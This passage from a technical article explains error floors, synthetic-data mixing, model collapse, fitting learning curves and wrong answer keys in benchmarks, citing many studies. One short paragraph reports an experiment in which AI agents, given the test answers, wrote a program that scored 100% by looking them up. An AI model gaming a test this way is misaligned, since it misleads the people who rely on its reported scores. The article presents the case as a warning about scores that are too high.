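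Most datasets have one label per case and no probabilities, so researchers usually estimate the irreducible error from the error of a nearest-neighbour rule, using a result by Cover and Hart. If the rule errs on 18% of cases, the irreducible error lies between 10% and 18%. The result assumes so much data that the nearest neighbour is almost identical to the new case. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) compared several kinds of estimator, running 2,500 simulations for each of several problems with known answers. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate, but they needed at least 1,000 examples per class to keep the 95% range of their errors under five percentage points, and 2,500 when each case had only four features.

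Dai and colleagues could check such estimates against exact values on their credit and peer-review tasks. With 4,000 examples, the nearest-neighbour range often lay entirely above the true irreducible error, especially when the true value was low. Deleting the irrelevant fields from the data reduced the discrepancy but did not remove it. An overestimate can lead a developer to stop improving a model that could still get better.

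A score above a reliable limit is a warning sign. Dai and colleagues gave AI agents access to the test answers and asked them to write programs that would score well. On 500 credit memos, where the limit was 97.5%, one program scored 100% by looking up the answers. Under the true probabilities, the same predictions would be right 96.1% of the time.

### Training image generators on noisy pictures

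An image generator that learns from noisy pictures but has to produce clean ones belongs in the second row of the errors-in-variables table, which covers noisy inputs in training and clean conditions in use. Daras and colleagues measured the value of noisy images with a method that corrects for noise of a known strength, much as the slope correction does. The way this method works explains why it needs some clean images.

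The generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise of any strength from an image and then create pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. To train on a picture that is already noisy, the method adds more noise and has the network predict the picture as it was before the addition. If the added noise is as strong as the original noise, the two contribute equally, on average, to the network's input, so subtracting twice the predicted added noise from that input gives the best estimate of the clean picture. Other strengths need a different multiple.

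The correction works only for steps that involve more noise than the picture already had. Noisy pictures therefore can't be used to train the last steps, which remove faint noise and settle fine detail. The model has to learn those steps from clean pictures, but a few help a lot, as the results for the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images show at the heaviest noise level in the main experiments (lower scores are better).

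| Training images | Score |
|---|---|
| All clean | 1.99 |
| 10% clean, 90% noisy | 2.81 |
| 1% clean, 99% noisy | 3.53 |
| All noisy | 11.93 |
| 10% of the clean images, nothing else | 17.30 |

Adding just 600 clean images to the noisy set removed most of the gap. The score may overstate how well models trained on the mixtures perform, because it penalises errors in texture less than errors in structure, and models can't learn texture from the noisy images.

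When the noise was a quarter as strong, it took 1.1 to 1.25 noisy images to replace one clean image, instead of 1.5 to 1.75. Some of the remaining disadvantage came from the training recipe, which Daras and colleagues had adopted from work on clean data. On ImageNet, longer training and a few adjustments closed about half the gap between the mixture with 10% clean images and the fully clean set, without any new images.

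All of these pictures were at most 64 pixels on a side, and the researchers had added the noise themselves. The correction depends on knowing the noise strength, so someone with old photographs, blurred and compressed to unknown degrees, would have to estimate the damage first.

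## Whether the training data match the conditions of use

Training examples can also come from the wrong source, like the synthetic radio signals or robot recordings made in too few rooms. A calculation with a simple average shows how high the resulting error floor is and how soon it matters.

### The bias floor

Suppose someone estimates an average from n measurements that scatter around the true value with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of them comes from a second source, whose average is higher by b. The estimate then settles p·b too high, however large n becomes. Random scatter adds a variance of about σ²/n, so

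squared error ≈ σ²/n + (p·b)²

The first part is the term of a learning curve that shrinks as data are added, and the second is the curve's floor. The table uses p = 1% and b = σ = 1.

| Measurements | Shrinking term | Floor | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.000101 |

The variance and squared bias are equal when n = σ²/(p·b)², where p is the share of shifted measurements, b is the size of the shift and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With a shifted share of 1%, they are equal at 10,000 measurements, and the next hundredfold increase only halves the mean squared error. An unlimited supply of this mixture gives the same error as 10,000 measurements from the right source. Discarding the shifted 1% would remove this error floor and shrink the dataset by 1%. With a shifted share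 of 10%, the floor already matters at 100 measurements.

The floor exists because the shifted measurements are all off in the same direction. If half were too high and half too low by the same amount, the errors would cancel, as random label errors do.

### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved a similar result for regression, where a model predicts a number from d input features. Real and synthetic examples have the same kinds of input, but a different rule produces the answers. If c² is the average squared difference between the two rules' answers and p the synthetic share, then with many examples per feature

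test error ≈ σ²·d/n + p²·c²

This is the formula for the average, with d quantities to estimate instead of one. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping. They count as synthetic any data whose source differs from that of the test data, so the result also covers human-made data from other sources.

The theorem describes the limit as data grow, which may be far off. With 1% synthetic data and c equal to σ, the floor equals the shrinking term only at 10,000 examples per feature. At 20 examples per feature, the synthetic share would have to be about 22% for the two to be equal. Language models often train on about 20 tokens per parameter, but they are not linear regressions, so this comparison is only suggestive. The theorem also assumes that nothing in an input reveals its source. A document's opening words often reveal it,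 which helps explain why junk text did so little harm to Mohri and colleagues' larger models.

The group also trained two-layer neural networks on handwritten digits, mixing original labels with labels from another network. As the share of these synthetic labels rose, the learning curves slowed and then flattened, and the effect faded only as the share approached zero. Among networks trained only on synthetic labels, with 10,000 to 50,000 examples, performance degraded more in the larger ones.

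For language, they trained a 124-million-parameter model on simple children's stories and had it write more from the same prompts. Mixing the new stories into the training set slowed the fall in loss. The researchers expect a plateau eventually, but these curves did not reach one. A larger language model wrote the "real" stories, which is consistent with the researchers' definition because the same model also wrote the test stories.

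### How to remove the floor

The simplest remedy is to train only on matched examples, if there are enough of them. When there are few, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, show that it is better to keep the mismatched examples and give them less weight. Rearranging their formula for an average with the best possible weight gives

effective sample size = n + m/(1 + m·b²/σ²)

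for n matched and m mismatched measurements. If the shift b is a tenth of σ, the mismatched measurements have these values.

| Mismatched measurements | Worth in matched ones |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 100 |

An unlimited supply of mismatched data adds as much information as σ²/b² matched measurements, where σ² is the variance of a matched measurement and b is the bias of the mismatched data. If σ²/b² is 100, the mismatched data doubles the effective sample size when there are 100 matched measurements, but increases it by only 1% when there are 10,000. The error still approaches zero as matched data grows, because the best weight on the mismatched data shrinks.

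The best weight depends on the shift, which people seldom know, so Jain and colleagues chose it by testing on held-out matched examples. In one experiment they classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the mismatched source. Weighted training did better than training on either source alone, whereas the results of simply pooling the two could get worse as the number of mismatched reviews increased.

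Dohmatob and colleagues also studied weighting and concluded that it doesn't prevent collapse. As both kinds of data grow without bound, any fixed weight on the synthetic data leaves a floor on the error, and the best weight tends to zero. This is consistent with the result of Jain and colleagues, which concerns how to use a limited matched sample.

Fine-tuning, which trains a model on the mismatched data first and then on the matched data, also removes the floor. For example, a learner that moves its estimate 1% of the way towards each new measurement will hover around a value that is off by p·b when trained on a mixture. If the matched measurements all come last, each one removes 1% of the remaining shift, and after 500 of them less than 1% of the shift is left. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, proved the corresponding result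 for regression trained step by step, as neural networks are. Mixed training left a floor proportional to p² and to the squared mismatch, while fine-tuning left none. Joly and colleagues trained their radio network in the same order.

### When models train on their own output

Much of the debate over synthetic data concerns repeated rounds of training on it. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 for the decline they saw when each generation of a model trained on the previous generation's output. One objection is that real data remains available as synthetic data accumulates. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), models did not collapse when they trained on the original data together with all the synthetic data generated so far.

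Estimating an average again shows why. Suppose the first generation estimates the average from n real measurements, and each generation then produces n synthetic measurements scattered around its own estimate. If each new generation uses only the previous generation's measurements, each round adds a new error with variance σ²/n. If it pools all real and synthetic measurements so far, the new error in generation k is divided by k, so it adds a variance of only σ²/(n·k²). The table gives the squared error as a multiple of σ²/n.

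| Generation | Replacing old data | Keeping all data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.64 |

The last figure is π²/6, and *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the argument to many other statistical models. Keeping the real data therefore prevents the error from growing without limit, but the synthetic data never helps in this example, because the error stays above that of the first generation.

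This addresses a different claim from the one in *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al.), which holds the generator's mismatch fixed while the training set grows. Here the generator learned from the real data, so its mismatch is about σ/√n and shrinks as the amount of real data grows. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse among researchers, so some of the disagreement is over what the term means. The practical question is whether generators improve as fast as the training sets that include their output grow.

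A second objection is that developers can check synthetic data before using it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting the good examples is enough to prevent collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an image generator retrained 40 times on its own handwritten digits kept producing clear digits when a checker filtered them, and degraded badly otherwise. In the paper's regression analysis, however, the estimate improves at first and then settles at the value the checker uses as its standard. Verification therefore replaces the generator's bias with the checker's. This helps much more when the checker runs a program to see whether it works than when the checker is another model with similar gaps.

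### Synthetic images

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, measured learning curves for networks trained on generated images and tested on real ones. For classifiers of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, loss fell as a power law from 125,000 to about 4 million synthetic images, but more slowly than with real ones. The curve was nearly flat with default prompts and settings, and better choices made it steeper. Beyond 4 million images, loss fell more slowly than the power law predicted. A larger network delayed this slowdown to about 8 million images, so part of the apparent limit came from the size of the network. The remaining gap between synthetic and real images arose mainly because the generators could not draw some categories recognisably.

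The researchers also trained CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. They had Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, draw a picture for each caption, and compared these pictures with the originals as training data. The scores are average accuracy on 15 classification tasks.

| Captions | Synthetic pictures | Real pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
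| 8 million | 27.4% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
| 16 million | 33.9% | 49.8% | 51.9% |
| 128 million | 42.9% | 62.3% | 63.4% |
| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

Adding synthetic pictures to real ones gained 6.6 points at the smallest dataset size and 0.4 at the largest, as one would expect if mismatched data is worth a limited number of matched examples. Synthetic pictures alone were also worth less as their number grew. Eight million did as well as somewhere between 2 and 4 million real pictures, but 371 million did slightly worse than 16 million real ones. If each synthetic picture were worth a fixed fraction of a real one, the ratio between the two would have stayed constant. The network's fixed size may explain some of the change, since it was probably too small for the largest sets.

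The gap between synthetic and real training pictures also varied by task. With 371 million captions, models trained on synthetic pictures scored 95.7% on ten common kinds of object, against 97.0% for models trained on real pictures. On the hundred categories of CIFAR-100, they scored 26.2% against 75.6%. Large enough synthetic sets could beat the real ImageNet photographs on sketches and artistic renditions, which photographs also match poorly.

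Newer image generators have so far produced worse training data for classifiers. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 100,000 images from each of 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025, then tested them on real photographs. Accuracy declined with newer generators when the prompt was just the category name. The newer images followed prompts more closely and looked better, but they covered a narrower range of what real photographs show and had less realistic fine texture. Detailed captions written from real photographs helped, although anyone who has those photographs could train on them directly.

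### Synthetic text

Developers of language models mostly use rewritten text, in which a model restates a real document in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on up to 200 billion tokens of web text, rewritten text, invented textbooks and mixtures of these. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone, and it had the lowest fitted loss floor of all the mixtures. Rewritten text alone did no better than web text, and textbooks alone did much worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks never did.

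Kang and colleagues take the lower floors as evidence against strong model collapse. Their results conflict with the theorem less than it seems, because the theorem assumes that real training data and test data come from the same source. Their natural text was unfiltered web pages, and their test text came from 14 other collections and Wikipedia. Neither the natural nor the synthetic text matched the test text, so a mixture could easily match it better than either alone.

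Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text and measured its loss on more text from the same source, so the real training text matched the test text. With careful tuning, the real text alone gave a loss of 3.55. Adding rewritten versions of each document lowered the loss steadily to 3.41 at 32 versions, where it levelled off. They estimated that reaching this loss with real text alone would take 1.48 times as much of it. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64, and inserting generated explanations between the parts raised it to 1.80, with less sign of a plateau.

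Synthetic text can therefore help even when the test data match the real training data, as Jain and colleagues' calculation predicts when real data is scarce and the mix of real and synthetic data is well chosen. The generator had also trained on far more text than the small model, so it may have supplied knowledge that the 200 million tokens lacked. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the value of a paraphrased token relative to a fresh one depends on model size and levels off as paraphrases accumulate.

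The largest test so far is *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on data with eleven different shares of rewritten text, from none to all, and fitted a scaling law whose loss floor depends on the share. One penalty raises the floor as natural text disappears and another raises it as rewritten text disappears, so a mixture can have the lowest floor. From small runs, they forecast that a 32% share of rewritten text would be best for general text at a budget of 10^22 operations. They then trained four 22-billion-parameter models at that budget, with shares of 0, 32, 50 and 100%, and the 32% model was the best. The table shows loss in bits per byte of test text, where lower is better.

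| Test text | Natural text only | 32% rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (English web pages) | 0.827 | 0.828 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 |
| 4chan posts | 1.162 | 1.023 |
| Computer code in 100 languages | 1.106 | 0.694 |
| Average of 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 |

Rewriting made no difference on ordinary web pages, the source in the table closest to the educational web pages used for training. A third of the total gain came from computer code, which the training text covers poorly and which the rewriting model had been trained on. On mathematics and code benchmarks, the best share of rewritten text rose to 100%. Much of the benefit therefore came from correcting a mismatch between the natural text and the test material.

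The rewriting model did not set a ceiling, since the 32% model beat it on 10 of the 16 sources with about a tenth of its training computation. In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of real text and trained the rewriter on that text, with only 1,000 documents of outside help. Mixtures still beat the best run on natural text at every model size up to 3 billion parameters. Repeating the 5 billion tokens instead made the loss worse after about three passes. For the largest model, the best rewritten share rose from 13% with a budget of three passes to 71% with a budget of 24. Rewriting helped less with a different source of natural text.

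Synthetic data therefore raises performance most when real data is scarce, when the alternative is repeating the real data, or when the generator captures something about the conditions of use that the real data leaves out. The gains level off once the model has learned what the generator can add, and a large fixed share of synthetic data can then limit its performance.

### What would settle a case

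*Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (Karr and Ruane, 2026) trained four kinds of classifier to tell which of three viruses a DNA fragment came from, using fragments with randomly altered letters, and then tested them on fragments without those alterations. Accuracy fell steadily until about 75% of letters had changed, then collapsed. DNA has four letters, so if every replacement is equally likely, a fragment altered that much carries no information about the original. All the training sets were the same size, so the experiment can't show whether milder damage limits accuracy permanently or whether more fragments would have made up for it.

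Learning curves at several mixing shares, all measured on test cases from the conditions of use, can separate the possible causes of a plateau. Someone considering synthetic data could train with synthetic shares of 0, 10, 20 and 40%, at training set sizes covering at least a hundredfold range. If the model can't tell the sources apart and mismatch is the cause, the excess error floors at 10, 20 and 40% should be in the ratio 1 to 4 to 16, because the excess grows with the square of the synthetic share. If the network is too small, all the curves will level off, including the one without synthetic data. If each synthetic example merely counts for less than a real one, the gaps between the curves will close as the training sets grow.

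Two further runs would show whether a floor matters in practice. One gives the synthetic data its best weight at each dataset size, and the other trains on all the synthetic data before the real data. If either run keeps improving at sizes where the plain mixture has stopped, the floor came from how the developer combined the data, and the developer doesn't need to discard the synthetic part.

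## Whether an observed plateau is a true limit

Researchers cannot measure an error floor directly. They infer it from a learning curve that covers a finite range of dataset sizes, and such a curve provides only weak evidence of where the floor is.

### Two curves that fit the same data

Suppose error follows 0.04 + n^(−0.4), which has a floor of 4%. The pure power law 0.305·n^(−0.157) has no floor but gives the same errors at 1,000 and 100,000 examples.

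| Training examples | Error with a 4% floor | Error with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 10,000 | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| 100,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 million | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 2.4% |

Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, the curves are never more than 0.7 points apart, but they lead to opposite decisions about whether to collect more data. If a company went from 100,000 examples to 10 million, it would gain less than a point on one curve and halve its error on the other.

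With 1,000 test cases, an error rate near 7% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is larger than the gap between the curves. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points takes about 16,000 test cases. The experimenter also has to average results over several training sets of each size.

With errors E₁, E₂ and E₃ at three sizes, each the same multiple of the one before, a little algebra gives the floor of a curve of the form c + a·n^(−b):

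c = (E₁·E₃ − E₂²) / (E₁ + E₃ − 2·E₂)

The next table keeps the errors at 1,000 and 100,000 examples exact and changes only the measured error at 10,000.

| Measured error at 10,000 examples | Calculated floor |
|---|---|
| 6.0% | 4.7% |
| 6.5% (the true value) | 4.0% |
| 7.0% | 1.9% |
| 7.18% | 0% |

An error of half a point in one measurement can cut the fitted floor by more than half, and an error of two-thirds of a point removes it. The radio engineers had the same problem when a straight line and an S-shaped curve, fitted to the same results, gave data requirements that differed tenfold. This sensitivity may also explain why the floors fitted to filtered web text showed no clear order.

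### Estimating the saturation level

The usual method is to fit a formula that includes an error floor. *Seer*, a doctoral thesis by Kadie (1995), describes an early system that ran a decision-tree program on many subsets of a small dataset and fitted a curve to the results. In one example, it predicted 78.8% accuracy with 218 training examples, and a real run with that many came very close. The same curve predicted a maximum accuracy of 86.2% with unlimited examples, which no run could check.

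Researchers haven't agreed on which formula to fit to learning curves. Kadie traces the practice back to 1919, when a psychologist compared 40 curve shapes on data from people learning to type. Viering and Loog recommend trying several formulas, including ones with a non-zero floor, and judging each on training sizes left out of the fit. Many researchers fit a straight line to the logarithms of error and training size, but that line is a power law without a floor, so this method can't detect one.

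A simple rule for when to stop collecting data doesn't detect a floor either. Mohr and van Rijn define a point on the curve after which multiplying the data by a fixed factor, such as ten, reduces error by less than a small margin, such as one percentage point. The curve with the 4% floor reaches this point at about 28,000 examples. The power law also reaches it, at about 1.4 million examples, although its error would keep falling towards zero. The rule shows when more data stops being worth its price, which is often what a company needs to know, but that point may change if the company finds cheaper data.

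In the early 1990s Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used the training error as well. Test error falls as data grows, while error on the training examples rises, because a model of fixed size finds more examples harder to fit. The two approach the same level from opposite sides. In least-squares regression with d weights, where the true rule is linear and the noise has variance σ²,

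training error ≈ σ²·(1 − d/n)

test error ≈ σ²·(1 + d/n)

The midpoint is therefore close to the floor, σ², long before the curves meet. With 100 weights and 1,000 examples, the test error is still about 10% above the floor, but the midpoint is within 1% of it.

This method fails for a network that reproduces every training label, because its training error is zero at every training set size and the midpoint is half the test error. For example, when 20% of labels are flipped, the rule that copies the nearest neighbour's label has a midpoint of 16%, which is below the irreducible error of 20%. The method can also mislead when the network is too small, because training and test error then converge to a level that a larger network could beat. Their convergence shows only that more of the same kind of data would not improve this network.

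Collections of learning curves allow a broader test of extrapolation, and the results are discouraging. Yan and colleagues cite earlier benchmark studies in which fitted formulas often did no better at choosing the best learning method than picking whichever was ahead at the last measured size. Estimates of an error floor are unlikely to be more reliable, because they require an accurate value rather than just a correct ranking. In Yan and colleagues' own collection, the typical squared error of a four-constant power law was more than ten times as large on curves that got worse at some point as on curves that improved steadily. They measured this error at the sizes used for fitting, and extrapolating to new sizes should be harder still.

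### Plateaus that the data did not cause

A network that is too small will plateau whatever the quality of its data, as the speech model did at 170 hours of audio. Training a larger network on the largest training set can test for this. A lower error at that one point is enough to show that the plateau was not the data's limit.

Training that is too short also produces a false plateau. Suppose every run makes 10,000 updates with 100 examples in each, so it processes a million examples in total. A run with 10 million examples available will leave at least nine million of them unused, and its error will be about the same as with a few million. If training for longer on the largest set lowers the error, the training schedule caused the plateau.

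Fixed regularisation is harder to notice, because the setting may have been a good one at first. Take a model that multiplies a single input by a weight, where the true weight is 1 and both the input and the noise have variance 1. Training minimises the average squared error plus λ times the squared weight, which gives

learned weight = 1/(1 + λ)

however many examples there are. The best λ is about 1/n. An experimenter who tunes λ with ten examples will choose about 0.1, and if that setting stays, the weight will settle at 0.91. The excess error then has a floor of about 0.008. At 10,000 examples this is roughly 80 times the excess error of a model with a retuned penalty. Viering and Loog therefore advise choosing such settings afresh at every training size.

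Finally, a curve can flatten because scores are near the test's maximum. An improvement from 99.0% to 99.5% looks flat on a graph of accuracy, although it halves the number of mistakes. Plotting the error on a logarithmic axis or using a harder test shows the gain. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped the science exam GPQA Diamond from its main index in September because models had saturated it. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it also removed 30 of the 70 problems in another science test, CritPt v2, because seven leading models had solved them on all five attempts. On the full test, a model that solves those 30 problems and 20 of the other 40 scores 71%, and one that solves those 30 and 24 of the others scores 77%. On the 40 harder problems alone, they score 50% and 60%, so the gap grows from 6 points to 10.

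### Curves that get worse with more data

A curve can also rise and then fall. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, call this peaking, and deep learning researchers call it sample-wise double descent. It tends to happen when the number of examples is close to the most that the model can fit exactly.

Least squares again gives an exact example. Suppose a model has 100 inputs, the part of the answer that depends on them has variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. With fewer examples than inputs, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the method picks the set with the smallest weights.

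| Training examples | Average squared error on new cases |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.01 |
| 90 | 2.85 |
| 110 | 3.03 |
| 150 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 |

With about 100 examples, only one set of weights fits the data, and those weights must be very large to reproduce the noise. The error at 110 examples is therefore three times the error at 50, while the floor is a quarter of the error at 50, so comparing only these two sizes would wrongly suggest that more data hurts. A ridge penalty, retuned at each size, removes the peak in error.

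Dipping is a rise in error from which the learning curve never recovers, even with unlimited data. Loog and Viering trace it to a combination of two conditions: the model can't represent the true pattern, and training optimises something other than the score. Suppose half of all cases belong to class A and have a reading of 0. Another 49% belong to class B and have a reading of 1, and the last 1% also belong to B but have a reading of 100. A learner fits a straight line to labels of −1 for A and +1 for B, and answers B where the line is above zero. With 20 examples, the sample usually contains no extreme readings and the line separates the classes perfectly, so the error averages about 9% across samples. With unlimited data, the extreme readings always flatten the line so much that the learner classifies every reading of 1 as A, and the error is 49% even though every label and reading is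 correct. Logistic regression, which doesn't penalise a line for overshooting the label, would reduce the error to zero.

How common this is depends on the learning method. In their curated set of 72 tabular datasets, Yan and colleagues found dipping in 7.1% of curves and peaking in 4.4%. Their statistical test can produce up to 5% false alarms, so the peaking figure alone is weak evidence, but the peaks for one classical method appeared where theory predicts, when the number of examples was close to the number of inputs. For the simple neural network, rescaling the inputs to a common mean and spread removed most of the bad behaviour. Some of its peaks came from the way the batch size interacted with the number of examples. Yan and colleagues also saw the network improve suddenly after slow progress. Mohr and van Rijn call such a flat stretch an intermediate plateau, and no formula that assumes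 steadily diminishing returns can predict its end.

### Ceilings made by the test set

Errors in the answer key of a test such as MMLU cap the score when they are unrelated to the model's own mistakes. If 6% of the answers in the key are wrong in this way, a perfect model scores 94%, and correcting the training data won't raise a plateau at that score.

The outcome is different when the same process produced the training and test labels. The firm that marks business refunds as sales queries would mislabel 4% of the test tickets in the same way. A network that had copied the firm's mistake would score 100%, and a network that sent every ticket to the right department would score 96%. The learning curve measured on those labels would approach zero error, even though the true error levels off at 4%. Wrong test labels can therefore hide a real plateau as well as create a false one.

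In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets. They used a model's predictions to flag suspicious labels, then asked several people to check each one. They estimated that 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, with about 6% in the ImageNet validation set and 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These figures are lower bounds because people checked only the flagged labels.

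They also found that larger networks reproduced the systematic errors more often than smaller ones. On the ImageNet images whose labels they had corrected, a small network did better than a larger one that had beaten it on the original labels. So a test set with related errors can make a larger model look better because the model has learned some of the mistakes.

### Audits of language-model benchmarks

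Errors in answer keys matter more as questions get harder, because fewer people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the exam's makers, who are the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, describe each question as having an unambiguous solution that is easy to verify, but auditors have found that this is not true of every question.

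Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had outside experts, several AI models and their own reviewers check every question. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so not all 1,143 repaired questions had wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions for four models from the time of the audit. The last two columns cover only questions where the wording or the answer changed.

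| Model | All, original | All, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The ratio of the two gains implies that the changed questions make up about a quarter of the text-only set. If a perfect model matched the original answers on only a fifth of those questions, its score on the original exam would be about 80%.

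One repaired question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often drafts would be accepted if the same model played both roles. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory. Before the change, a model that answered "always" scored zero.

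The size of the gain is less certain than the existence of errors. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find suspicious questions and to support repairs, so some corrections may lean towards what models tend to say. They also work at Alibaba, whose models were among those tested. But *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study with a different purpose, also found many errors. Its researchers closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically impossible. They had chosen questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may not apply to the rest of the exam.

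The error rate in the answer key varies by subject. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't accept at first, more than a third of the answers in mathematics and in biology and medicine were wrong. In physics and engineering, most of the answers were too hard to verify. Such a benchmark can therefore rank models partly by their strengths in the subjects with the best answer keys.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis notes that scores on it aren't comparable with its earlier results, because the earlier test left out questions with images and the new one includes 272. A graph joining the two sets of scores would show a step caused by the change of questions.

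Smaller tests have errors too, and checking them can take little work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, had people review the questions on three multiple-choice exams for which at most one of several models matched the answer key. The reviewers found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in the other two exams. This method misses any wrong key that more than one model matched. Such errors can hide a floor because the test counts the models' wrong answers as correct.

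Removing the easy questions from a test raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If two of CritPt's 70 answers were wrong, capable models would always miss them, so both would remain among the 40 hard problems, and their share would rise from 3% to 5%. As models improve, mistakes in the answer key will account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong.

### Deciding whether a curve has reached its data's limit

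The checks below run roughly from least to most resource-intensive, and a clear result at any step can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Check the test labels.** Have experts relabel a random sample of test cases from the conditions of use, without seeing the original labels. Checking only the cases that the network got wrong would miss the errors it shares with the labellers. If the curve changes on the corrected labels, use those from here on.
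2. **Change the training at the largest size.** Train a larger network, train for longer and retune the regularisation. If the error falls, the plateau belonged to the old set-up.
3. **Draw the curve over a wide range.** Use at least a hundredfold range of sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with several random subsets at each and settings retuned every time. On logarithmic axes, a floor bends the curve. In the first example above, the slope falls from 0.20 in the first tenfold increase to 0.11 in the second.
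4. **Predict a point before measuring it.** Fit formulas with and without a floor to all but the largest size, then compare their predictions with the measured error there. If both predictions fall within the measurement error, the data can't tell the formulas apart, and any reported floor should come with the range of values that fit almost as well.
5. **Improve the data.** Correct a modest random sample of the training examples and train a new network on that sample alone. If it beats a network trained on the full original set, more data of the original kind is very unlikely to close the gap. If it loses, the sample may simply be too small, so continue training the original network on the corrected examples and see whether its error drops below the plateau.

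For the ticket company, the last step might mean correcting 20,000 tickets out of a million. If business refunds are the problem, the sample would contain about 800 correctly labelled ones, and a network trained further on those would probably start sending business refunds to the right department. If its error didn't fall, the next step would be to try more informative inputs, such as the customer's account history, since relabelling can't add a fact missing from the ticket.

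## Evidence from image recognition and medical imaging

Most large image studies pretrain a network on millions of web pictures with rough labels, then fine-tune it on a smaller task with careful labels. Their learning curves plot the score on the smaller task against the number of pretraining pictures. Wrong labels in pretraining need not put a floor under the final error, because fine-tuning on careful labels can correct what the network learned from the wrong ones, much as fine-tuning on matched data removes the floor left by a mixture.

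### Networks that were too small

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) used 300 million web pictures that an algorithm had sorted into 18,291 categories. About 20% of the labels were wrong, and some of the errors were systematic, such as confusing tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. They pretrained a 101-layer network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million pictures, then adapted it to detect objects in photographs. The detection score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pictures and did not level off. It reached 36.7 with all 300 million, compared with 34.3 after pretraining on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs.

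An earlier group had seen detection scores stop improving at 100 million pictures. Sun and colleagues suggest that those pictures were less varied and had noisier labels, but they put more weight on the size of the networks. Their own results fit that explanation, since moving from ImageNet to the 300 million pictures gained 1.87 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one. They did not retrain on the earlier group's pictures, so the labels may still have played a part. The review *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) found signs in every such study it covered that network size was limiting the results.

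Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, went up to three billion roughly labelled pictures and two billion parameters. Their smallest network had the same error however many pictures it trained on. A mid-sized one got stuck at 27% error with 30 million pictures but reached 19% with larger sets. Only big networks gained from the larger sets, and the biggest still improved between one and three billion pictures. The group fitted the best results with

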